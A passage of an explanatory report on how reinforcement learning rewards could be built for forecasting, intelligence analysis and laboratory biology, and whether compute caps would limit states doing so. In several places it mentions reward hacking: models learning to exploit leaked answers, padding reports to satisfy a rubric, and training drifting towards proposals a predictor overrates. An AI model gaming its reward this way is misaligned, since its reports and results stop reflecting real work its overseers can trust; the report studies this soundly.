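Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on past events, as long as the model has no access to the answers. A model may remember an event from pretraining, so developers use events from after its pretraining data ends. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that this leaves the newest models with the fewest usable questions. Older models have more, but they are worse starting points. The usable events may also come from an unusual period. For example, a model trained only on events from an economic boom could forecast badly in a recession.

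Web search is another source of leaks. Many developers rely on search engines' date filters to prevent them. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389, and found that later information often got through.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If a developer in 2024 keeps only questions with known answers, the answer to this one must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2036. Such leaks inflate test scores, and in training they can teach the model to look for leaks instead of forecasting.

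Answers can't leak in these ways if the events haven't happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 500 new questions a day, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The models searched the web and made forecasts one evening, and the system looked up the answers the next. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved over eight days. The models could consult prediction markets, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to copy the markets' forecasts.

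This method is slow even for next-day questions. About 36% of these questions had no available answer when the system checked, and the researchers discarded them. At four attempts per question, the rest yield about 1,300 scored attempts a day, so the small training run of 61,440 attempts described earlier would take about 48 days.

### Too few independent events

Luck affects every outcome, and forecasting the same question repeatedly doesn't average it out. If a model makes eight forecasts of one election, the same result determines all eight scores. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and one always says 70% while the other always says 60%. The first forecaster's average score is better by only 0.01, but on a single question it is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. It would take about 340 independent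 questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

Intelligence questions are often not independent. Twenty questions about one war may all depend on whether a single offensive succeeds. Ye and colleagues asked about each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. This worked better than using one date per event (0.626 against 0.668), perhaps because the model saw each event with different amounts of evidence. But the model still had only 1,028 outcomes to learn from.

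Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, isolated the effect of luck by using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one small model for getting close to the true answer. For another, he treated the answer as a percentage and drew a random outcome, so an answer of 60 became 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the right format reached about 67.5%, so the random outcomes taught the second model nothing useful. In a separate experiment on real events, models settled on answering 50% to everything.

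These results probably understate how well training on resolved forecasts works. Levy later noted that he had used a version of GRPO that is now known to harm calibration, and other groups have succeeded with thousands of questions.

A developer can reduce the noise by rewarding the model for matching a market price instead of the outcome. Levy did this with 512 markets, and models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained only on market prices would struggle to beat the market. Many of the secret questions that matter to an intelligence agency also have no market.

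### The drift towards certainty

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but standard GRPO can undo this when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. Half of a model's attempts say 80% and half say 100%. The table shows the advantage that training assigns to the attempts that say 100%:

| Version of GRPO | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
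|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the mean only | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Also divides by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.60 |

The large penalty for being certain and wrong keeps the model from overstating its confidence. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that penalty the same size as the small gain for being certain and right. Since the event usually happens, the model learns to forecast 100%.

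In Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' study, the model trained with standard GRPO placed 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for the version that skipped the division. The standard GRPO model also put the chance of one unlikely event at exactly zero. Ye and colleagues proved that the division can distort probabilities on questions with any number of possible answers, sometimes by making a model less confident instead of more. In their experiments, it made the model overconfident and worsened its Brier score but hardly changed how often its top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

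Omitting the division fixes this problem, but models can become overconfident in other ways. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues showed the model each question only once because repeating questions made it overfit severely and learn the particular outcomes. Lee and colleagues warn that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, even though nobody could have been that sure beforehand.

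### Rare crises

Intelligence agencies exist partly to warn of wars, coups and surprise attacks, which are so rare that they provide very few examples. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a coup in any year. A model that always forecasts 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.02, while one that always forecasts 2% has an expected score of 0.0196. The reward is therefore nearly the same for a model that forecasts the correct probability and one that rules out coups entirely.

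The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, penalizes this mistake much more heavily. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens gets an infinite penalty unless the developer caps it. But Mantic found training was more stable with the Brier score, possibly because its penalty can never exceed 1. Because of the same limit, a model is penalized no more for missing a war than for missing a football result. A developer could give crises more weight, but then a handful of cases would dominate the training.

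Past frequencies are also a poor guide to events without precedent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, appeared in November. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander adds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

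Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the main comparison of models with superforecasters doesn't test the kinds of questions the company's clients ask, even among the questions meant to require human judgement. One of its examples is whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument. The distinction still matters for intelligence work, because a model can learn from thousands of sports results and have little practice with a crisis that has few precedents.

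### What an outcome can't grade

A good forecast can come from poor analysis. Afifi and colleagues describe a case in which their trained model estimated the chance that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The model searched for his 2024 campaign positions and listed in its notes, as an open question, whether he would change his approach "if elected". The safeguard against leaked answers had blocked two of the pages it tried to read. The model answered 20%, and no meeting took place, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.04. A reward based on the outcome would have been 0.96 out of 1, even though an experienced reviewer would have rejected the analysis.

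*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can also encourage reasoning that rationalises the result. Over many questions, bad reasoning should fail more often than good reasoning, but detecting the difference can take hundreds of independent events, as the earlier calculation shows.

Judging sources is a separate skill, and outcomes test it only indirectly. One of Levy's trained models read a news summary in which another AI system wrongly concluded that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had been broken in the way the question required. The model put the probability at 100%, while the market put it at less than 1%. That error was unintentional, but a foreign intelligence service trying to mislead an analyst would make its false report fit the other evidence. A model trained on ordinary news would have had little practice at spotting that.

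Explanations of a leader's intentions are even harder to score. Suppose two analysts both give a 30% chance that troops massed on a border will attack. One thinks the leader is bluffing to win concessions, and the other thinks he is afraid of being attacked himself. They get the same Brier score, but a government might stand firm if it believed the first analyst and offer reassurance if it believed the second. Conditional questions, such as whether he would attack if the government sent reinforcements, can help separate the two explanations, but they can be scored only if the government takes the action in question.

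Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study the problem. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. This lets them observe the outcomes of decisions that weren't originally made, but only within the game.

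Some questions never resolve, even for the agency that asks them. If an analyst judges that a state has a hidden weapons programme and inspectors find nothing, the programme may not exist or the state may have hidden it well. A developer who trains only on questions with known answers will leave out the programmes that stayed secret, so the model could learn to recognise the signs of badly hidden ones.

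### The American analytic standards as a rubric

For the work that outcomes can't score, an agency could turn to its own standards for good analysis. In the United States these are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The table paraphrases its nine standards for analytic tradecraft and suggests how a developer might check each one:

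| The analysis should | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of its sources | A judge with access to the original reports |
| Express and explain uncertainty | A program for the wording, outcomes for calibration |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | A judge |
| Consider alternatives | A judge |
| Be relevant to its readers and address implications | The readers |
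| Argue clearly and logically | A judge |
| Explain how its judgements have changed or stayed the same | A judge with access to earlier reports |
| Make accurate judgements | Outcomes, if they ever become known |
| Use visual material where it helps | A judge |

The directive also gives numerical ranges for probability words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". A program could use these ranges to score written assessments, but only roughly. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.20 for a forecast of 55% and 0.04 for a forecast of 80%. A developer who wanted a useful reward would have to ask the model for a numerical probability as well.

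People apply the standards inconsistently when they work alone. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a rubric based on the directive. Individual grades had poor reliability, even though the graders were trained. Averages across several graders had good to excellent reliability, and Marcoci and colleagues recommend using at least three graders for each report. They expect real intelligence problems to be harder to grade than the invented ones.

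If three experts graded each report, even a small training run would cost millions of dollars. An agency would more likely have an AI judge grade the reports and use expert panels to test the judge. This approach would have the usual weaknesses of rubric rewards. For example, if the rubric gives credit for an alternative explanation, a model could learn to add one to every report, even an implausible one.

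Consistent grading wouldn't show that higher-graded reports are more accurate. An agency could check this by having panels that don't know how events turned out grade old assessments, then comparing the grades with the outcomes. That would show whether the standards reward accuracy on questions that eventually resolved, but not on those where the truth stayed secret.

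## Can biological models and laboratory experiments supply the reward?

Some developers avoid the cost and delay of new biology experiments by computing the reward, either from a model that predicts how cells behave or from the stored results of old experiments. Small language models trained this way have become much better at answering biological questions. Other developers connect a language model to a working laboratory, which has led to better laboratory methods within months. The main published projects of this kind are good evidence that models can use experimental feedback, but they put the results into the model's input and did not use them as a reinforcement learning reward to update its weights.

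### A predictive model as the verifier

A virtual cell model is a program that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as turning down one of its genes. Developers train it on laboratory data, and it can then make new predictions almost at once. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues used such a program to train a language model. The program served as a soft verifier, which is a predictive model whose uncertain output replaces a measured result as the reward.

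Each question asks whether turning down gene A in a certain type of cell will change the activity of gene B. The language model reasons in writing and answers yes or no. The predictive model separately estimates the probability of a change. The reward is proportional to the likelihood that the language model's answer is correct, according to *Reasoning with cells*, an account by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation that ran the project. If the predictive model gives a change an 80% chance, "yes" would earn 0.8 and "no" would earn 0.2.

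The verifier can be very small. In one version, Istrate and colleagues used a two-layer neural network with 64 hidden units. They trained it on laboratory results from three types of human cell and used its predictions for a fourth type as rewards for a language model with 3 billion weights. Training the language model took about ten days on eight GPUs, which would cost about $3,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

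The table converts the models' published error rates, measured against real laboratory results, into counts per 1,000 questions. About 139 of those questions involve a real effect. The F1 score combines the share of real effects that a model finds with the share of its predicted effects that are real. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Real effects found (of 139) | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
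| Language model before training | 74 | 418 | 0.23 |
| GEARS, a specialised predictor | 25 | 3 | 0.30 |
| SUMMER, a language model with a knowledge database | 87 | 24 | 0.70 |
| Trained with the soft verifier | 112 | 84 | 0.67 |
| Trained on experimental results | 115 | 53 | 0.75 |

The untrained model performed close to chance, and a model with 32 billion weights did about as badly. Training with the soft verifier removed most of the false alarms, but many remained. A laboratory that followed up every predicted effect would waste 84 of 196 tests, compared with 53 of 168 if the model had trained on experimental results.

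This comparison favours the experimental version, which had trained on results from all four cell types. When Istrate and colleagues used only a fifth of the data, the soft verifier and the experimental results scored about the same, at 0.59 and 0.58. A random mixture of both rewards scored 0.65. The two rewards covered different questions, so some of that gain may have come from training on more questions.

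Rewards based on the Gene Ontology, a database of what is known about each gene, helped when the model trained on them before experimental results and hurt when it trained on them afterward. Istrate and colleagues conclude that it is best to train on broad, noisy knowledge first and precise measurements later.

The rbio1 method trains a model without additional experimental data, but its soft verifier had already learned from experiments on other cells. The method gets more use out of existing experimental data, and a field with no such data could not build this kind of verifier.

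### Old experiments as an answer key

Stored results can also serve as an ordinary answer key. The biotechnology company Owkin trained models with 8 to 32 billion weights on more than 300,000 checkable questions and answers about drug discovery (*OwkinZero*, 2025). The availability of such resources varies by field. In *Reasoning4Sciences*, Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026) counted the published models, methods, datasets and benchmarks for reasoning models in 28 disciplines. The physical sciences had the most, followed by the life sciences, then the social sciences and humanities. Fields that depend on laboratory work were especially short of these resources.

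A model can also score well against an answer key without learning biology that applies elsewhere. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 models to study this problem. In one task, the model receives the normal and mutated versions of a stretch of DNA and a description of a pathway (a chain of interacting molecules in the cell). It must name the disease that the mutation contributes to. The researchers kept some pathways out of training to test whether the skill would carry over to them.

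These results are for a model with 1.7 billion weights. A "pass" is one run through the training data, and "imitation" again means supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar pathways | Accuracy on unseen pathways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass of imitation | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| 4 passes of imitation | 86.6% | 73.6% |
| 8 passes of imitation | 89.3% | 72.5% |
| 32 passes of imitation | 87.9% | 68.7% |
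| 8 passes of imitation, then 1 of reinforcement learning | 86.0% | 72.0% |
| 8 passes of imitation, then 16 of reinforcement learning | 92.4% | 81.5% |

Longer imitation training kept improving performance on familiar pathways after it had begun to reduce performance on unseen ones. Reinforcement learning from a well-trained starting point then improved performance on both. Fesser and colleagues report a gain of about five percentage points on unseen DNA pathways in the text of their paper, but their detailed results show nearly ten. The same training recipe also scores 81.5% in one set of results and 89.3% in another. Because of these discrepancies, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

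Part of the gain may come from the model learning to state its final answer clearly. In another task, the model chooses the best drug target from five genes for a disease it hasn't trained on. Before reinforcement learning, a program could extract a final answer from 79% of the 1.7-billion-weight model's responses, and 55% of all responses were correct. If responses without an extractable answer counted as wrong, about 69% of the rest were right. After four passes of reinforcement learning, the program could extract an answer from every response, and 67% were correct. Clearer final answers could therefore account for the whole improvement on this task.

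Another test withheld some cell types from training, rather than a disease. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the unseen types from 39% to 95%, while accuracy on the types used in training reached 73%. A model would not normally do so much better on unseen types, so the 102 questions about them were probably easier.

Fesser and colleagues also varied the mix of training while keeping the total at eight passes, although a pass of reinforcement learning takes more computation than a pass of imitation. Three passes of imitation followed by five of reinforcement learning gave 78% on unseen DNA pathways, compared with 71% for imitation alone and 62% for reinforcement learning alone. Further pretraining on 200,000 biology documents also helped, especially on unfamiliar material. Each run needed one GPU for at most a week.

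They argue that biology is a harder test of generalisation than mathematics, because an unseen pathway may work by a different mechanism, whereas a new mathematics problem often has a familiar structure. They graded only final answers, so they can't rule out that the models found shortcuts. *DC-W2S* (2026) warns that rewarding correct answers can also reinforce flawed reasoning, which may later mislead a laboratory.

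### How a verifier's errors reach the trained model

A soft verifier's probabilities should limit the damage from its errors, because a doubtful prediction produces only a small difference in reward. Standard GRPO removes this protection when it divides by the standard deviation, the same step that can make forecasts overconfident. Suppose $k$ of $G$ attempts answer "yes" and the verifier gives "yes" a probability of $p$. The rewards are then $p$ and $1-p$, and the advantage of a "yes" is

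$$A_{\text{yes}}=\frac{p-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}=\pm\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

The sign is positive if $p$ is above 0.5 and negative if it is below, and $p$ has no other effect on the advantage. If one of four attempts answers "yes", its advantage is +1.73 whether the verifier is 99% sure or 51% sure. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.735 and 0.015. The published rbio1 formula includes this division. Small extra rewards for format change the numbers only when some attempts follow the format and others don't.

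The verifier's errors are also mostly systematic, so they don't average out. *VCWorld* lists poor data, gaps in coverage and batch effects as the usual weaknesses of virtual cell models. Batch effects are differences between laboratory runs that have nothing to do with the biology. If a batch effect makes a gene look active, the predictive model may learn the error and pass it on to the language model, which then adds a written explanation that could make the error more convincing.

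The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative acknowledges that soft rewards risk producing an inaccurate model. Its team compared rbio1 with other models on questions with laboratory answers, which tests average accuracy. A more direct check would count how often rbio1 repeats the soft verifier's mistakes.

For some tasks, no good predictive model exists. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google, studied aptamers, which are short strands of DNA that fold into shapes that stick to a particular protein. They compared 12 computed scores with laboratory results for 1,441 strands, 292 of which bound to a muscle protein called myoglobin. For each score, they calculated how often it would rank a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder. Ten of the scores did this between 36% and 52% of the time, where guessing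 would give 50%. The other two reached 73% and 76%, but they measure only how well the DNA folds and use no information about the protein.

A reward based on a score near 50% would teach a model almost nothing about binding, and one based on a score of 36% would tend to train it in the wrong direction. The strands in this test came from AI agents that already had folding tools, so the scores might predict binding better on a less selected set. Predictors also work better for some proteins, for which biologists have far more structural data. A developer would need to test the predictor on laboratory results from the same kind of task before using it as a reward.

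Simple computed scores need checking as well. *CellFluxRL* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) used seven of them to train a model that generates microscope images of cells. Before this training, the model sometimes placed the nucleus outside the cytoplasm that should surround it, so one score rewards keeping the nucleus inside. The published formula divides the overlap between nucleus and cytoplasm by the area of the cytoplasm, which can give a misplaced nucleus a higher score than a correctly placed one. If the cytoplasm is 100 units, a nucleus of 20 units that lies entirely within it scores 0.20, while a nucleus of 40 units with 10 of them outside scores 0.30.

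The formula may be a misprint, and other scores penalise nuclei of unusual size. Wu and colleagues also kept the trained model close to the original to limit reward hacking. Their model improved on all seven scores, but they had trained it on those scores, so the improvement is weak evidence that its images are more faithful to real cells.

### Working laboratories and the model's prompt

New experiments avoid a predictive model's errors, but they are usually too slow for millions of attempts. Most laboratory projects therefore use in-context learning, in which researchers put the results in the model's prompt and the model uses them to propose the next experiments. The model's weights stay the same, so a new session without those results starts with only the model's original knowledge.

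OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The project used a harmless test gene to study molecular cloning, a routine way of copying a piece of DNA in bacteria. GPT-5 proposed changes to the procedure, scientists tried them, and the best results went into the next prompt. Each cycle took one to two days. The final procedure produced 79 times as many verified clones as the original from the same amount of DNA.

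Feedback explains only a small part of that gain. Over five rounds with feedback, GPT-5 made joining the DNA pieces 2.6 times as efficient. It made transferring DNA into bacteria 36 times as efficient in a single round, for which it chose 13 variants before seeing any results. The project is therefore stronger evidence of GPT-5's existing knowledge, combined with laboratory tests that could identify its best idea, than of learning from experiments.

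The scientists first measured each variant only once, and many of the best joining variants did less well when retested, as they would if luck had raised their first scores. If all 44 variants had been equally good and their measurements had differed only through random error, the best would still have looked about 2.2 standard deviations better than average. Three repeat experiments confirmed the final 79-fold result.

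The protein project described earlier, which OpenAI ran with the laboratory-automation company Ginkgo Bioworks, was much larger. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the test protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. A program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out, and only two of the 480 plates of experiments in the main series had serious design errors.

As with cloning, it is hard to tell how much GPT-5 learned from the results. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a jump in performance in the fourth round, just after the researchers had given the model web access, data-analysis tools and a paper on the previous best method. They had also themselves improved two of the main ingredients before that round. OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it demonstrated the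 savings on one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried one of the mixtures on 12 other proteins, they could detect nine of them.

In the first three rounds of the same project, a language model playing a senior scientist scored each design before the robots ran it. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores, and costs also fell in rounds without any scoring. Using those scores as the reward might have trained the model that wrote the designs to earn high scores without producing better mixtures.

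Owkin ran a more careful test of learning from feedback, reported in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026). A language model chose which genes to disturb to change the appearance of cells. In 800 replicated tests, a model that received the earlier results made 53.4% more discoveries per feature on average than one that relied only on what it already knew. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels that marked each earlier choice as a hit or a miss, so it had come from the results and not merely from a longer prompt.

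The benefit of feedback depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named nonexistent genes in roughly 33% to 45% of cases and gained almost nothing from feedback. Sonnet 4.6 named them in 3% to 9% of cases and gained 11 discoveries with the best strategy. This difference may explain why some earlier studies found that language models ignored experimental results.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) compares ordinary language models with AssayFormer, a model trained to use results from earlier rounds. Feedback helped the language models, but it helped AssayFormer much more. AssayFormer found more hits overall, although it did relatively poorly without feedback. A developer can therefore combine training with in-context learning, using stored experiments to teach a model how to learn from new ones without updating its weights after every round.

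The projects differ in what the results changed:

| Project | Source of feedback | What the results changed |
|---|---|---|
| rbio1 | Predictive models, a knowledge database and stored experiments | Weights |
| Harvard and Google study | Answer keys | Weights |
| Cell images | Automatic scores | Weights |
| Cloning with Red Queen Bio | New experiments by people | Prompt |
| Protein mixtures with Ginkgo | New experiments by robots | Prompt |
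| Google's DNA strands | New laboratory tests | Information given to the agents |
| Owkin's feedback tests | Results of earlier choices | Prompt |

In-context learning needs far fewer results than reinforcement learning, partly because a prompt can contain more information than a reward. In Google's project, an AI agent analysed a disappointing round and found that 97% of the strands that stuck to the wrong things shared one type of folded structure. In the next round, the agents mostly avoided that structure when designing strands for myoglobin. A reward would have been only a low score for each strand, with no information about what the strands had in common, so the model might have needed many more failures to stop proposing them.

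### What laboratory rewards would require

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and many updates, and a laboratory can allow many of one but few of the other. The earlier estimate for Ginkgo's laboratory was five years, and the table adds estimates for two other laboratories. It again assumes 60 updates, as in the small training run, with one round of experiments before each update.

| Laboratory | Tests per round | Time per round | Time for 60 rounds | Tests in 60 rounds |
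|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning by hand | 8–10 | 1–2 days | 2–4 months | About 500–600 |
| Google's DNA strands | About 1,000 | About 10 days | About 20 months | About 60,000 |
| Ginkgo's protein mixtures | About 4,900 | About 1 month | About 5 years | About 295,000 |

Google's laboratory comes closest to matching the small run's 61,440 attempts. Synthesis and materials cost about $3 per strand, so 60 rounds would cost around $180,000. A well-funded organisation could afford that, but the trained model might be good only at designing strands for a few proteins. Aptamers are also unusually convenient to work with. Cutts and colleagues estimate that a round of protein or antibody design takes three to six weeks, because the laboratory has to make each protein before testing it.

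The Ginkgo researchers describe their scale of data generation as "sufficient to support reinforcement learning". The number of tests is plausibly sufficient, since they collected almost 150,000 data points, but six rounds would have allowed only six updates on fresh attempts. A developer could get more from the data by turning it into questions, such as which of two mixtures makes more protein, and training a model on them many times. This would train the model to predict results, which would only indirectly teach it to design mixtures. A good enough predictor could then serve as a soft verifier for new designs, with regular laboratory tests to catch its errors.

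Random noise makes each test less informative. At first, repeats of the same protein mixture varied by more than 40%. The typical variation fell to 17% after Ginkgo's staff improved how they handled the ingredients. With four repeats per mixture, two mixtures must differ by about 24% for the gap to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 57% if the variation were 40%. Training can average out this noise over many comparisons. Testing all the attempts in a GRPO group on the same plate would also help, because anything that affects the whole plate would largely cancel when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean.

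Measuring the wrong property is a more serious problem. Google's laboratory measured binding by attaching the protein to tiny beads and counting the strands that stuck. Between the first and second rounds with myoglobin, the share of strands that at least doubled in abundance rose from 6.5% to 12.4%. But many also stuck to bare beads or other proteins. After correction for the bare beads, the success rate among new designs had fallen from 10.2% to 3.7%. A reward based on the uncorrected measurement would have reinforced general stickiness. With checks for this in place, the agents changed their designs, and the success rate rose to 33.5% in the third round.

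The Ginkgo results also depended on the container. Robots tested most mixtures in plates with 384 tiny wells, where less oxygen reaches the reaction than in larger tubes. Of the six best mixtures listed in the paper, the one with the lowest cost per gram in tubes made the least protein in the small wells. Measurements from the small wells are therefore a proxy reward, and training on them could have favoured mixtures that work well there over those best suited to larger-scale production.

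### Hands-on skill

An experiment can also fail because of how someone carries it out. Biologists learn many laboratory skills by practice and often don't write them down, such as how to handle delicate cells or notice that a sample looks wrong. Scientists call this tacit knowledge. If a good design fails because of poor handling, the laboratory reports a failure, and a training algorithm would make the model less likely to propose that design.

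Automation makes handling more consistent but doesn't remove the problem. In the Red Queen Bio project, a robot carried out both the standard cloning procedure and one of GPT-5's early variants. The variant beat the standard by 2.1 times with the robot and 2.4 times with human scientists, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did. A reward based on improvement over the standard would therefore have worked with either, while one based on the number of colonies would have depended heavily on who did the work. At Ginkgo, people still prepared and loaded the materials, and OpenAI notes that the practical details needed experienced operators.

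Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Only nine people finished, so the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures.

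Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The results for work on a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Good answers to written questions therefore don't reliably predict success in the laboratory.

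The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and current models are much stronger. Its participants were novices, while a state's biology programme would employ trained scientists. These scientists would already have much of the practical skill that the novices lacked, so they might gain more from a model that helps them choose and design better experiments.

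## What would a state have to build, and would a compute cap limit it?

A state that wanted to train models for planning, intelligence or biology could start with what it already has. Armed forces run staff colleges, simulators and exercises; intelligence agencies keep old assessments; and many governments fund laboratories. Most of the new work would be adapting these to score a model's attempts, which they weren't designed to do. A treaty that limits computing power would leave much of that work unrestricted.

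### Five possible investments

| Investment | What it can score | Main error | What it needs | Does the state already own it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert graders | Whole plans and assessments | Shared doctrine and deference | About two hours of an expert's time per verdict | Yes, in staff colleges and analytic offices |
| Simulators | Success against a modelled enemy | Missing or wrong rules | Programmers, weapons data and processor time | Often, for training officers |
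| Exercise records | Estimates of movement, supply and timing | Nobody fights back in earnest | Staff to collect and clean the data | Yes, but for other purposes |
| Archives of resolved assessments | Forecasts of events whose outcome is now known | Only some questions ever resolve | Analysts to restate old judgements as questions | Yes, in intelligence agencies |
| Automated laboratories | Physical results, such as yield | Measuring the wrong property | Robots, materials, scientists and days or weeks per round | Partly, though companies own many |

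The archive is probably the cheapest to convert. An analyst would have to turn each old judgement into a question, a probability and an outcome. If each took half an hour, 10,000 judgements would take 5,000 hours and cost $250,000 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. Mantic improved its forecasting model with about 10,000 questions. But training on the archive would teach a model only to forecast, not to judge sources or explain a leader's motives.

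Exercise records are mainly useful for correcting a simulator. They can show how long a brigade really takes to cross a river and how many of its vehicles break down on the way.

Expert graders are too slow to supply the reward. Grading even the small training run described earlier would occupy about 170 officers for a year, but a staff college could check a cheap verifier's grades on a sample of plans. Most of these assets are likewise best used to test and correct a cheap verifier.

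### Keeping a cheap verifier accurate

A recent experiment in AI research shows how much difference such corrections make. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-weight model to propose better ways of training small language models. Scoring a proposal directly means training a small model with it, which can take about 45 GPU-hours. At that rate, scoring 25,600 proposals would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

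The researchers instead had a second language model predict each proposal's result from the records of 100 real experiments, and they based the reward on its predictions. Occasionally they ran real experiments on the proposals the second model rated highest and added the results to its records. On standard language models, the trained model's proposals helped about 2.6 times as much on average as those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, though they won only 57% of direct comparisons.

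When Lin and colleagues did not update the records, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random. Training had moved the model towards proposals that the records didn't cover and the predictor overrated. A one-time purchase of expert verdicts or experiments could go out of date in the same way.

Biology is the field best able to supply new corrections to a predictor, because a laboratory can test the designs the predictor rates highest. An intelligence agency can wait for new forecasts to resolve. Nobody can run the real test of a war plan, so planners have to use a panel or an exercise instead, and either may have the same errors as the predictor.

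### What a state has that a company lacks

Secret outcomes give an agency an advantage because a model can't have read answers that were never made public. The agency could therefore use decades of its own records instead of only recent events. It may also have learned from a defector or captured files whether a suspected weapons programme existed. But these answers come disproportionately from programmes that failed to stay secret, and the model could still pick up hints about the outcomes from public history.

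A state can also order officers to grade plans, whereas *MA-Bench* relied on four planners to check its judge. But more graders help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each grader's error has a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average of $n$ grades then has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

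Averaging the grades of three graders cuts the error variance to a third if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance only to two thirds, and even a hundred graders leave slightly more than half of it. Officers who studied the same doctrine, or who guess what their general wants to read, will make many of the same mistakes. Their grades would also agree, so a state that judged its graders by their agreement could mistake deference for reliability. Hiding who wrote each plan would help with deference, but graders would still share the errors that come from their doctrine.

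This problem may be worst for the governments most attracted to AI command. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists among the PLA's senior ranks, China's leaders could seek AI-enabled command to overcome possible disloyalty. But an AI system trained on grades given by officers would learn from the people those leaders distrust.

Few states have fought enough recent wars to check their simulators or graders against real results. Secrecy makes the shortage worse by dividing the available data. In the earlier example, it took about 340 independent events to tell two fairly similar forecasters apart. If five agencies each hold 200 suitable outcomes and can't share them, none can reliably tell the two forecasters apart, although together they have more than enough data to do so.

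### Training costs and proposed treaty limits

Published reinforcement learning runs have used from about 10¹⁹ to more than 10²³ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them. Four of these limit training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes the lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose 10²⁷.

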